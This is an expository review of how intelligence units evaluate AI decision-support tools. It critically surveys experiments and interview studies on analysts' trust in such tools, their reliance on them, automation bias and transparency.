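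*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) examined how language models rate the reliability and political leaning of 2,302 news outlets, using expert ratings for comparison. The models' training data may have included information about many of these outlets' reputations, but a new informant has no public reputation. An analyst assesses him by asking how he could have learned what he reports and why he is reporting it. Accurate ratings of news outlets are weak evidence that a model can make that assessment.

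General benchmarks are useful for ruling models out. A model that can't distinguish "unlikely" from "likely", or that scores worse than someone who admits to guessing, won't do better with secret reports and sources who sometimes lie. A good score is a less reliable guide to performance on intelligence work, because benchmark questions have known answers and nobody wrote the source texts to deceive the reader.

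A unit can run a test closer to its own work by using its closed cases. It might take 100 questions whose answers it now knows, add the reports that were available at the time, and run them through the tool exactly as analysts use it. Some questions should have no answer in the reports, and some sets of reports should include one that later proved false. If the tool gets 80 right, the 95% interval runs from about 72 to 88%, which is narrow enough to judge whether a stated 95% is credible. The cases should never have reached the press, because otherwise the model's training data may include their outcomes.

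## Experiments with analysts and other security staff

Customers receive a tool's output through the judgement of an analyst, who may have ignored a correct detection or believed a false one. Unlike error rates and reliability diagrams, experiments can show how often this happens, provided that the researchers know the right answers and record what people do with the tool's answers.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

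*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, for instance by asking people how far they agree with the statement "I can trust the system". *Reliance* is behaviour, seen in whether a person switches to the tool's answer. *Accuracy* is how often the person's final answer is right. The three can change independently, as an invented case shows.

Suppose an analyst judges many tiles before she sees the launcher detector's output, and she and the detector disagree on 100 of them. A tile either holds a launcher or doesn't, so one of the two is right each time. In summer the detector is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements, but after snow falls it is right in only 30.

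| How the analyst treats the tool | Right in summer | Right after snow |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 60 | 30 |
| Never follows it | 40 | 70 |
| Follows it 60% of the time, at random | 52 | 46 |
| Follows it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong | 76 | 73 |

In summer, the analysts in the last two rows both follow the tool 60 times in 100, and they might well give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. But one gets 52 cases right and the other 76, because the second can partly tell good outputs from bad ones. Accepting the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is called *appropriate reliance*. A single accuracy figure can hide a lack of it. The analyst who always follows the tool gets 60 cases right in summer without exercising any judgement, and nobody will notice until snow makes the tool less accurate.

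To measure appropriate reliance, an experiment has to record the person's first answer, the tool's answer, the final answer and the correct answer, and few experiments record all four.

### The Scorecard Table with airport officers and Homeland Security analysts

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, which Blasch and colleagues derived from Directive 203, rates a tool against nine standards: sourcing, uncertainty, the separation of data from judgement, alternatives, relevance, logic, consistency, accuracy and visual presentation. Its developers expected that a tool meeting these standards would be more transparent, that people would then trust and use it more, and that the person and the tool together would perform better as a result.

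Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested parts of this chain in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. Most of the team worked at Arizona State University, but two of the checklist's developers took part and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the work. The researchers built two tools, each with a more transparent version designed to score well on the checklist and a less transparent version designed to score badly.

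The first tool, Facewise, compares the photograph on an identity document with a live picture and indicates whether they show the same person. The researchers recruited 152 security officers at three American airports and excluded six who were very slow and inaccurate. Each officer worked through 80 pairs of faces, half easy and half hard, with many of the hard pairs drawn from a database of siblings. The officers gave their own answer first, then saw the tool's and could change theirs. Of the 146 officers in the analysis, 73 used a less transparent version that showed only "same" or "different". The other 73 used a version that also showed a confidence percentage, warnings when confidence was low, the features that most influenced the decision, and details of the people whose pictures were used to train the model.

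| | More transparent | Less transparent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | below 0.001 |
| Trust, first questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 |
| Seconds per decision | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% | 0.097 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions had the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, transparency raised trust on one questionnaire and made officers slower, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

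This reading overstates the contrast. In standard deviations of individual scores, the gain was about 0.4 on the first trust questionnaire, just under 0.3 in accuracy and about 0.2 on the second trust questionnaire. Judging by the means and spreads, the effect on accuracy was somewhere between a loss of half a percentage point and a gain of four and a half points. So there may be a small benefit, but the experiment fairly well rules out a large one.

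Officers using either version did about as well as the tool would have done alone, which makes their accuracy figures more troubling. Facewise was right on more than 95% of the easy pairs and about 60% of the hard ones, or roughly 78% overall. Officers may have corrected some of its mistakes and introduced as many of their own, but the results don't show how often they gave up a right answer or kept a wrong one. The software collected first and final answers, but Salehi and colleagues did not test whether officers' trust in the tool matched its performance, which they list as a limitation.

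The ratings also show a risk in using the checklist to choose a tool, because extra information made the more transparent version look more accurate. Officers rated it 2.82 out of 4 for accuracy and the other version 2.42, a significant difference, although both ran the same algorithm and made the same errors. Some of the extra information was also doubtful, because the software calculated its confidence percentage from a formula that assumes a normal distribution, not from a record of how often such scores had been right.

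In the second experiment, Homeland Security intelligence analysts used READIT, a tool that groups and summarises documents. Twenty-five volunteered and 23 finished, 11 with the more transparent version and 12 with the less transparent one. They had about an hour to search news stories from an invented city, find a terrorist threat that nobody had noticed, and explain its cause in 250 words. The collection included false trails, sets of documents that together suggested a plausible but wrong cause. Four researchers rated each analyst's explanation by how closely it matched the true answer.

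Both versions offered topic groups, a timeline and summaries. The more transparent one also let analysts open the original documents, gave numerical scores for how closely topics were related, and included a datasheet on the models and their training data. Analysts rated it higher on the checklist, at 27.8 against 19.9, and found it more credible and less risky. Their general trust was higher on both questionnaires, but not significantly. Trust differed clearly only on a group of questions about the tool's purpose.

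The reports scored 2.82 on average with the more transparent version and 3.33 with the less transparent one. This difference is too uncertain to show that transparency harms analysis, because with so few people and such varied scores, the true effect could be anywhere from about two points worse to one point better. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would have needed about 64 analysts in each group, more than five times as many as they had. They also suggest that some analysts misread one of the added displays, in which a bubble's size showed how normal a topic was, not how important. The analysts were looking for something abnormal, so this misreading would have led them to the wrong topics.

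Another limit is that the researchers improved READIT's summaries by hand before the analysts saw them. This kept bad prose from affecting the comparison, but it also removed many of the errors that transparency is supposed to help people catch. An analyst gains little from opening the original document if a person has already made sure the summary is right.

In both experiments, people who rated a tool highly on the checklist also trusted it more. On the first questionnaire, the checklist total accounted for about 31% of the variation in the officers' trust and 58% in the analysts'. But participants answered all these questions in one sitting, and each checklist item came with a description of what their version did or didn't offer. Someone who had just read that the tool "does not give any information" about its reasoning would be unlikely to rate it highly for logic. The strong correlation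 may also partly reflect how much participants liked the tool overall.

### Why the Pan experiment seems to disagree

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*. They recruited ten working British analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, each with at least three years in a job that involved analysing networks of contacts. The analysts used Pan, a system that the researchers had helped to develop. It answers questions in ordinary English about people, phones, vehicles and organisations.

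The exercise was based on a real investigation into the sale of an illegal gun. A text message offering to buy the gun had passed between a known criminal's phone and an unknown person's phone, and the analysts had to work out who the unknown person was. The data could not prove any answer, but the researchers expected analysts to settle on one man with links to both the unknown person's phone and a criminal group. Because of the pandemic, each analyst worked by video call and told a researcher what to type.

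All ten analysts saw Pan's answers as a network graph. Five could also read a description of each step Pan had taken, including its purpose and limits. For example, Pan searched for indirect links by finding the shortest path between two people or organisations, and stopped after three links. An analyst who doesn't know this may take an empty result as evidence that no connection exists. One of the five with descriptions began to make this mistake, but ten seconds later he had read about the limit and corrected himself. An analyst without the descriptions assumed that Pan returned every indirect link, and so discounted a key suspect.

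The researchers counted remarks in the transcripts that showed understanding or misunderstanding of the case and of the system. They also counted pauses of more than three minutes between questions. The analysts with the descriptions understood the system better (p = 0.042), misunderstood it less (p = 0.005) and had fewer long pauses (p = 0.009). They also reached a hypothesis sooner. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the case.

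Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that transparency improved the analysts' ability to reason and form hypotheses. But all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, and the researchers did not score the hypotheses for quality. The claim about better reasoning rests instead on the analysts' understanding of the system, their speed, and individual examples such as the discounted suspect. The researchers also made a significant result easier to reach by testing for a difference in one direction only, although earlier researchers had warned that transparency might do harm by giving people more to take in. A test that allowed for either direction would raise the p-value for understanding to about 0.084, which is no longer significant.

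| | Facewise | READIT | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 146 airport officers | 23 intelligence analysts | 10 intelligence analysts |
| Task | Decide whether two photographs match | Find a threat in a set of documents | Identify the likely owner of a phone |
| Extra information | Confidence, training data, influential features | Original documents, similarity scores, datasheet | Purpose and limits of each search step |
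| Time | Longer | No significant difference | Shorter |
| Trust | Higher on one of two questionnaires | Higher on one group of questions | Not measured |
| Quality of the conclusion | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not scored |

A difference in tasks explains part of the contrast. An officer who compares two faces makes a single decision, so he can't use what he learns about the tool to ask it a better question. Pan's users could rephrase their questions, as one analyst did by asking for "connections" after reading that "associated" returned only direct links. But the READIT analysts also had an open investigation with many steps, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

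The results fit better with differences in what the tools disclosed. Pan's descriptions covered the search the analyst had just run, including what it could not have found. They were also exact, because Pan searched by fixed rules that somebody could write down. Information about the people in Facewise's training pictures is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show an officer whether two particular photographs are of the same man. READIT's similarity scores showed analysts how closely topics resembled each other, but gave little indication of which topic contained a hidden threat.

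The bottom row of the table resolves much of the remaining conflict. Only two of the three experiments tested whether transparency led people to more correct conclusions, and neither found that it did. The findings are compatible if knowing a tool's limits helps analysts to use it faster and with fewer misunderstandings but has a small or still unknown effect on their final judgements. A larger trial of Pan that scored users' conclusions against a known answer would settle more than another trust questionnaire.

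Pan suggests an idea that is fairly easy to try with language-model tools. If a tool searches 8,000 reports for the 4th Missile Battalion and passes only five passages to the model, the screen could show both numbers beside the answer, along with the dates and collections searched. The analyst would then know that "no sign of movement" refers only to those five passages.

### Imagery analysts and random advice

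An experiment from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency comes closer to the launcher problem. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, recruited 75 analysts with a background in imagery, of whom 47 finished. They had about eight years of experience on average. They had to count the four-door saloon cars in four blurred satellite images, with a suggested count from what they believed was an AI. Two imagery analysts had counted the cars beforehand to establish the right answers.

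Hood drew each suggestion at random, without any AI, from a range centred on the true count, so the suggestions were right on average but a poor guide to any one image. Half of the analysts saw only the suggested number. The others saw a table of statistics for six supposed models, each with a different estimate, and learned how to pick the model that fitted best. Hood called the table the more explainable display.

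The analysts who saw the table counted more accurately, but their answers were no closer to the AI's suggestions, so the improvement can't have come from following the tool more. It can't have come from understanding the tool better either, because the table didn't explain how the tool worked. In the sample display, the six models estimated 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 cars. Estimates that far apart clearly show that the count is uncertain, which may have led analysts to check the image again. If so, a display could help analysts by showing disagreement between models, even when it explains nothing.

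The experiment also shows why more reliance isn't always better. Each suggestion was off by a random amount, so a careful analyst should have given it little weight. Hood had predicted that better explanations would increase reliance and counted the absence of an increase as a failed prediction, but for the customer it was good news. The monograph is inconsistent about what the analysts believed. Its opening summary reports that they thought they had relied on the tool more with the fuller display, while its table of results shows the opposite pattern. In either case, the analysts' own accounts of how much they relied on the tool did not match what they did.

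### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a tool more than its performance justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a tool's output even when it is likely to be better than one's own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

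Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by looking at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Automation bias followed a curve, and people who knew a little about AI were more prone to it than those who knew a lot. Beginners in many subjects similarly overestimate what they know.

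The earlier participants were members of the public, not soldiers, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They measured the two kinds of error in the five easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft gave the answer.

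Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The public had also done worse during practice, getting 52% right compared with the cadets' 77%. They probably had fewer correct first answers to abandon, so the real gap may be wider.

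The rates of rejecting right advice were almost equal, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but it is doubtful that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups, as Kahn and colleagues conclude. They say they counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and about 44% of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 rounds. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Since Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI confirmed, would count as averse. The true rate of aversion could be much lower than 44%. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because a person who switches to a wrong answer must have had the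 right one before.

The reason for the cadets' advantage isn't clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI, which is plausible, but the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of either. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice after controlling for group, though a linear analysis could miss a curve like the one in the earlier study. The cadets were also mostly men, had volunteered for a little course credit, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar.

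Trust in AI was a poor guide to reliance on it in this experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. From the trust questionnaire alone, one would have expected the cadets to follow it more often.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be correct, so the label had no bearing on its accuracy in the experiment. The cadets were willing to take a statement about testing at face value. In a real unit, this is sensible only if the statement is true and the tests covered the conditions the unit faces, which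 is the same issue raised by the contractor's desert images.

These findings all concern advice that a person can see. The experiment required people to look at every aircraft, so it did not test for errors like the missed launcher, where an analyst fails to act because the tool raised no alarm.

### Forecasters who discount algorithms

With forecasts, professionals may instead be in danger of relying too little on algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. According to a Boston University summary of the research, also titled *Algorithm Appreciation*, participants made numerical predictions, such as the probability that North America would impose sanctions on a country after a cyber attack. They then all received the same advice, but half were told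 it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a person.

*Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), the research company NSI's account of a briefing by Logg, describes an experiment that included national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. They relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. The experiment measured reliance and accuracy, so it did not need to ask participants about trust.

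When answers are numbers, reliance is a matter of degree. Researchers who study advice usually express it as a weight:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst estimates that a depot holds 30 vehicles, the tool estimates 50, and she then revises her estimate to 35, she has given the tool a weight of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its estimate.

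The right weight depends on how accurate each of them is. Let A be the average squared error of her own estimates and B that of the tool's. If their errors are independent and neither tends to count too high or too low, her final estimates with a weight w will have an average squared error of:

(1 − w)² × A + w² × B

This is smallest when w = A ÷ (A + B). If she and the tool are equally good, the best weight is 0.5, which halves her squared error, while a weight of 0.25 reduces it by only 37.5%. If the tool's squared error is half of hers, the best weight is two-thirds, which cuts her squared error by 67%, while a weight of 0.25 cuts it by 41%. An expert who moves only slightly towards a good tool therefore gains something but misses a good part of the possible benefit. She shouldn't simply adopt the tool's figure either, because even when the tool is better than she is, the two together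 do better than either alone, as long as they make different mistakes. If both work from the same blurred image, their errors will tend to coincide and the gain will shrink.

Discounting the algorithm in the experiment made the experts less accurate, but the same caution may be reasonable in their jobs, where the next algorithm may be worse. An analyst with a log of a tool's past estimates can work out A and B instead of guessing.

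*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) describes two studies on geopolitical forecasts. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict how they used the advice. A unit that surveys its analysts about a new tool may learn whether they will complain about it, but little about whether they will follow it when they should.

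### Changing the procedure instead of the tool

The simplest remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the tool's. The officers who used Facewise did this in both versions, because members of the same team had found in an earlier face-matching experiment that it improved accuracy. The cadets and members of the public in the aircraft experiments did it too. None of these later studies included a group that saw the tool's answer first, so they can't show how much the procedure helps. The procedure may also have reduced the differences the studies were designed to detect. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead, and also harder to correct, than analysts who open a tile with a yellow box already on it.

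Judging tiles before seeing the tool's output takes time, and an analyst can't do it for 10,000 tiles when the tool is meant to save her from opening most of them. She can do it for the tiles the tool selects if the software hides its output until she enters her answer and mixes in some unflagged tiles, as in a blind check of the tool's error rate. This also records the first answers, final answers and tool outputs that the unit needs to measure appropriate reliance, so it only has to add the correct answers later.

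Giving analysts a choice of display may also help. In a second experiment, Hood asked business analysts and editors from the intelligence agencies to count errors in a text. Some could choose between the simple and the detailed version of the AI's recommendation, while others were assigned one. Those with a choice were more accurate and more engaged, whichever version they picked. This is encouraging because such a setting is easy to provide. But counting errors has a clear answer and takes a few minutes, so a choice of display might matter less in a week-long assessment.

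Hood also found a reason to keep displays consistent. In two experiments with 103 and 157 online workers, participants decided whether imaginary films should go into production. Some practised with advice in words and then received it as percentages, or the reverse. Participants whom the researchers had led to feel like novices accepted more of the AI's recommendations after the format changed, while those led to feel like experts were less affected. The tasks, which used film posters, were very different from intelligence work and had no objectively right answers, so the experiments show a change in reliance, not an increase in error. Still, a contractor's update that replaces "likely" with "72%" could change how new analysts behave even if the underlying model stays the same.

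Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. If a detector has been right for months, an analyst has little reason to keep checking it. Her checks are then weakest when the first snow falls and the detector may start making errors. A unit could counter this by seeding the daily queue with old cases that the tool got wrong and telling analysts afterwards which errors they missed. The experiments in this section did not test this, so the unit would have to measure whether it works.

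In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues also draw on, Romeo and Conti conclude that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This fits the experience with Facewise, where more information made the same algorithm look more accurate. Before adding an explanation to a display, a developer should be able to say what the analyst can check with it. She can check "tracks visible at the lower left" against the image, for example, but not "confidence 91%".

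Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training against automation bias. The cadet study is the best sign so far that such training could work, but it compared people who had chosen a military career with people who hadn't. A proper test would randomly assign serving analysts to training or no training and give both groups the same tool, with errors in known places. It should also include tiles on which the tool flags nothing.

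## Interviews and workplace studies of intelligence analysts

In most of the experiments, people used an unfamiliar tool for a single session. At work, analysts use the same tool for months or years, hear about its faults from colleagues, and sometimes stop using it. Researchers know about this mainly from interviews, in which analysts value explanations more than one would expect from the experimental results.

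### Stories of gaining and losing trust

Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper began interviewing intelligence professionals about AI tools while working at Sonalysts, a US defence contractor. They used the critical incident technique, a structured interview about a real event. Each participant named a tool they had used and described what had made them gain or lose trust in it. In total, the study collected 30 incidents from 29 people, whose careers spanned many US military and intelligence organisations.

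In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper report early findings from nine naval incidents. For each story, a research team marked which of about a dozen factors linked to trust in earlier work were present.

| Factor present in the story | Gained trust (4 stories) | Lost trust (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the tool does, why or how | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by other people | 2 | 0 |
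| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

One participant recounted an incident aboard an aircraft carrier exercising off Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the officer directing the ship's tactical response. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there, given the ship's position and other intelligence. The software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, and the sailor didn't know this. In effect, somebody had set the threshold as if false alarms did no harm. A sentence on the screen explaining the setting would probably have prevented the report. The officer lost trust in the sailor's whole section, which took nearly half the deployment to regain it.

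The same row includes needs that a heat map would not meet. A captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool, and search-and-rescue planners missed errors because they did not understand the theory behind the software.

Nine stories are too few to rank the factors. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to almost 100% for understanding, and from 30% to 93% for usefulness. The counts also lack a comparison. If four in five tools at sea come with no explanation of their outputs, about four in five stories of lost trust will involve an unexplained tool, even if the missing explanation had nothing to do with the loss. To show that the missing explanation mattered, the researchers would also need to know how well people understood tools in which their trust didn't change, and the critical incident technique doesn't collect those cases.

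### The part played by colleagues

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed all 30 incidents and found 27 instances in which other people's dealings with a tool had affected the participant's trust. Seventeen of these involved work that others had done before the participant used the tool. In ten of the 17, trust depended on whether users or other experts had helped to develop the tool, and in the other seven it depended on who had labelled or entered its data. Of the remaining instances, seven occurred during use, as when a separate intelligence cell confirmed a threat, and three occurred afterwards.

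Some of this is good evidence about a tool's accuracy. One participant had seen inexperienced analysts label the training data under a procedure that did not let them express doubt or answer "I don't know". A model trained on forced guesses will tend to be too confident on the cases that people found hard. If the test images were labelled the same way, the test won't reveal the problem. An analyst who knows who did the labelling therefore knows something that the contractor's accuracy figure doesn't reflect.

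Endorsements from colleagues are weaker evidence. One naval participant had some trust in a tool before trying it, because the team already used it and the participant trusted the team. That is sensible if someone on the team has checked the tool. Otherwise, ten endorsements may all rest on one person's brief success with it, much as ten matching answers from a language model may all come from one informant.

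Colleagues can also damage a tool's reputation by misusing it. In a case one participant described, specialists needed a month or longer to reach a proper estimate, and by then less experienced users had passed the tool's quick figure to their superiors as fact. The specialists had to tell those users to correct it. The participant still thought the tool suitable for rough estimates but no longer trusted how others used it. Another participant could not tell whether a tool had missed an object or a colleague had dismissed the tool's alarm. A unit could settle that question by recording each dismissed alarm, who dismissed it and why.

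Dorton concedes that some of these cases may not be about trust in any special sense. Someone who hears that the training data is bad may only have learned that the tool performs badly.

### What people do after losing trust

Dorton, Harper and Neville followed up the study by looking at how people changed how they worked after such incidents. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) provides a 53-item checklist for developers, based on examples from this earlier work, eight new interviews and 30 incidents from a public database. Half of the new interviews were with people in defence and intelligence, and the rest were with people in aviation and healthcare.

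One signals intelligence team stopped relying on its tool to identify signals and used it only as a tipper, which tells operators where to look. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool detects 90 of 100 signals and correctly identifies 60% of those. A team that accepts both outputs gets 54 correct identifications. If its operators can correctly identify 80% of the detected signals themselves, using the tool only for detection raises the number to 72. A team can make this change without knowing how the model works, as long as it knows that the tool detects signals well but identifies them poorly.

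One team that had lost trust in a tool inspected every line of data before using it, which added a great deal of work. Another group changed an input in a known way to check that the tool responded properly. This test takes little effort, but it shows only that the software is working, not how often it is right. The reviewer who described it said analysts had learned to include the check if they knew who would be reviewing their brief, so they may have skipped it when someone else was on duty.

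One tool ran continuously and displayed nothing until it found its target, so its users thought it was broken. A participant became much less nervous about the lack of output after learning to trust the indicators that showed the tool was working correctly. Such indicators are useful, but a detector that is working correctly can still miss a target, such as a launcher at the edge of a wood.

Raw data can help users notice what a tool has missed. When an updated system no longer displayed it, users complained that they had lost the small cues showing where the AI had overlooked something, and the developers put the raw data back. These users had been checking the tool against their own reading of the signal without being asked to, and the update had removed their only way to do so.

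Some people stop using a tool altogether. One intelligence user abandoned a search tool that returned too many results and mixed original reports with junior analysts' comments on them. Another stopped using one because it did not treat "and", "or" and "not" as older systems had. Managers can easily miss this, particularly if the software counts everyone with an account as a user.

Sometimes analysts can't use a tool at all because the data it needs isn't available. One participant had helped to build models of countries' political, military, economic and social conditions and of the instruments of power available to governments. The models performed very well with enough data, but they would never have had enough in real operations, and the programme was cancelled. If a model needs 40 indicators, for example, and a unit has a 90% chance of obtaining each one, independently of the others,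 the unit will have the full set only about 1.5% of the time. Explaining the cancelled models' outputs would not have helped their users, but a trial with one month of ordinary reporting, before anyone built the full system, probably would have.

### What analysts want to know

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, consulted people in the field for its study *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study concluded that machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise very large volumes of data, but that much depends on the analyst's expertise. The study also advised those who introduce such tools to understand the conditions analysts actually work in, because people handle the output in very specific ways.

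The American interviews show that the stage of work and the time available can greatly affect what users need from a tool. A military user described a tool that gave a lot of information about each contact, but the operator had to go through the parameters to find out why it had declared one hostile. With seconds to decide, the operator needed to see the two or three criteria that had produced the label. The analysts who spent a month on an estimate would have had time to read everything. A display that suits one of these jobs will probably be wrong for the other, so a developer who is asked only for "more transparency" has very little guidance on what to build.

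Analysts' concrete requests are easier to act on. They want to see where information came from. One complained that a tool combined primary and secondary sources without distinguishing them, though analysts treat a report very differently from a commentator's opinion. Another described a dashboard that used only the variables for which data was easy to get and did not warn users about the rest. According to a foreword to the 2024 report by CETaS, the Turing Institute's centre for security research, questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources.

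They also want to know the conditions in which a tool fails, and what its outputs mean. The sailor on the carrier lacked one fact about a default setting. Users of a mapping tool believed that its red, yellow and green areas were correct but couldn't tell whether red meant "never go there" or "take extra care", so they couldn't act on it. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) calls for systems that explain their outputs and let users inspect and verify the goals and constraints of the underlying process. Pan's step-by-step descriptions gave its users something close to this.

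The intelligence staff whom Dorton and Stanley quote seldom ask for a recent error rate, though the lack of one is central to several of their stories. After a long break from a tool, one user trusted it again without any evidence, assuming that the developers had fixed its earlier failures. A drone pilot in the same collection, by contrast, wanted to reset his or her trust after every software update. The pilot was right, since an update can change a tool's errors. A short note with each new version could list what had changed, when the tool was last tested, on what data, and how many targets it had missed.

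Finally, analysts want someone they can contact when a tool has problems. One participant attributed much of their trust in a tool to being able to shout across the hallway and get a problem fixed quickly. Another had no idea how to reach the developers and could only commiserate with colleagues in the same branch. Direct contact is useful even when the model is completely opaque, because the person across the hallway may know that the feed went down at noon or that others have reported the same false alarm.

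### Whether a tool is "any good"

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research agency, often heard this question from people who were about to receive new AI tools. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) is a short guide to answering it, written by researchers who had found controlled experiments less helpful than they had hoped. Few military staff were free to take part, so the samples were often too small for a statistically significant result. The researchers could also rarely find out what would have happened if a commander had chosen differently.

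The guide distinguishes puzzles, such as where an enemy will attack, from mysteries. Someone can later check the answer to a puzzle. A question about a country's foreign policy in ten years is closer to a mystery, because an analyst can watch for signs but nobody has the answer yet. An analyst can therefore keep an error log for the launcher detector. For a model that drafts long-range assessments, she may have to check individual claims and accept that she won't know soon whether the whole assessment is right.

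For both kinds of work, Dstl recommends starting with questions that need no access to the model, such as what the analyst is trying to find out, who produced the data, and what they gained by producing it. Crime figures, for instance, depend on which incidents police officers choose to record and show little about crimes that officers prevented. The guide also suggests that the people who use a system should help define how others evaluate it.

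In one of the American cases, an intelligence user came to trust a tool with poor precision and a poor F1 score, because missing a threat was worse than reading false alarms. There was so much data that, as the user put it, "I had nothing to lose by using the tool". The reasoning resembles RAND's for prioritisation tools. But the user's satisfaction did not indicate how good the tool's recall was, because the user would have welcomed each useful discovery just as much if the tool had missed most of the others.

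Dstl suggests measuring workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a quick questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. A unit can use it before the tool arrives and several times afterwards. Under the guide, managers must assure analysts that their performance is not under review, and must keep that promise. The same condition should apply to any log of analysts' first and final answers. If a supervisor uses the log to grade people, analysts have a reason to agree with the tool, because a mistake they share with approved software is easier to defend than one of their own.

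The guide is less convincing on transparency. It claims that analysts decide faster when a system is open about how it works, and that a system they distrust slows everything down, but it gives no figures. Pan's users were faster with the extra information, but the airport officers were slower. The guide also accepts users' accounts of how well a system works, even if they misjudge their own performance, because their experience is relevant. Those accounts are reasonable evidence about workload, frustration and abandonment, but they don't help the unit judge the system's accuracy.

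More recent papers extend the case for workplace research. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026), on how experts in defence adopt AI, questions the rationalistic approaches that defence often uses and argues for studying adoption where people actually work with the technology. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust too narrowly. Both are right that laboratory studies will miss a reviewer's habits or a missing telephone number. But a careful account of why officers adopted a tool doesn't show that they were right to adopt it. To establish that, somebody still has to compare the tool's outputs with the truth.

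### Why interviews favour explanations more than experiments do

Part of the difference comes from the interviews themselves. In Dorton and Stanley's prompt, the interviewer asks people to think of a technology they really trust or don't trust, which brings out extreme cases. After hearing the story, the interviewer asks whether it was clear why the AI did what it did, but there is no matching question about how often the tool was right. The prompt is a shortened version of the earlier study's, so participants in that study were probably also asked whether the AI's behavior was clear. People who have just described a failure will naturally agree that they hadn't understood it.

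The technique also finds only errors that someone noticed, so it can capture a false alarm that nearly sent a crew to battle stations but not a launcher that everyone missed. Participants' memories may change over the years, and volunteers may have stronger feelings about software than their colleagues. One user in the collection said that their trust would be raised by "not even the algorithm, but the user interface". People can report such preferences quite accurately, but a developer who followed them could produce a tool that users liked more without reducing how often it was wrong.

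The interviews are more useful as a source of possible problems. Dorton and Stanley began with 101 items and found that 48 repeated others, which they take as a sign that their list was nearing completion. They claim only that each item applies to at least one incident, not how common it is. One incident is enough for this purpose, because a buyer who reads about the carrier can then ask about default settings.

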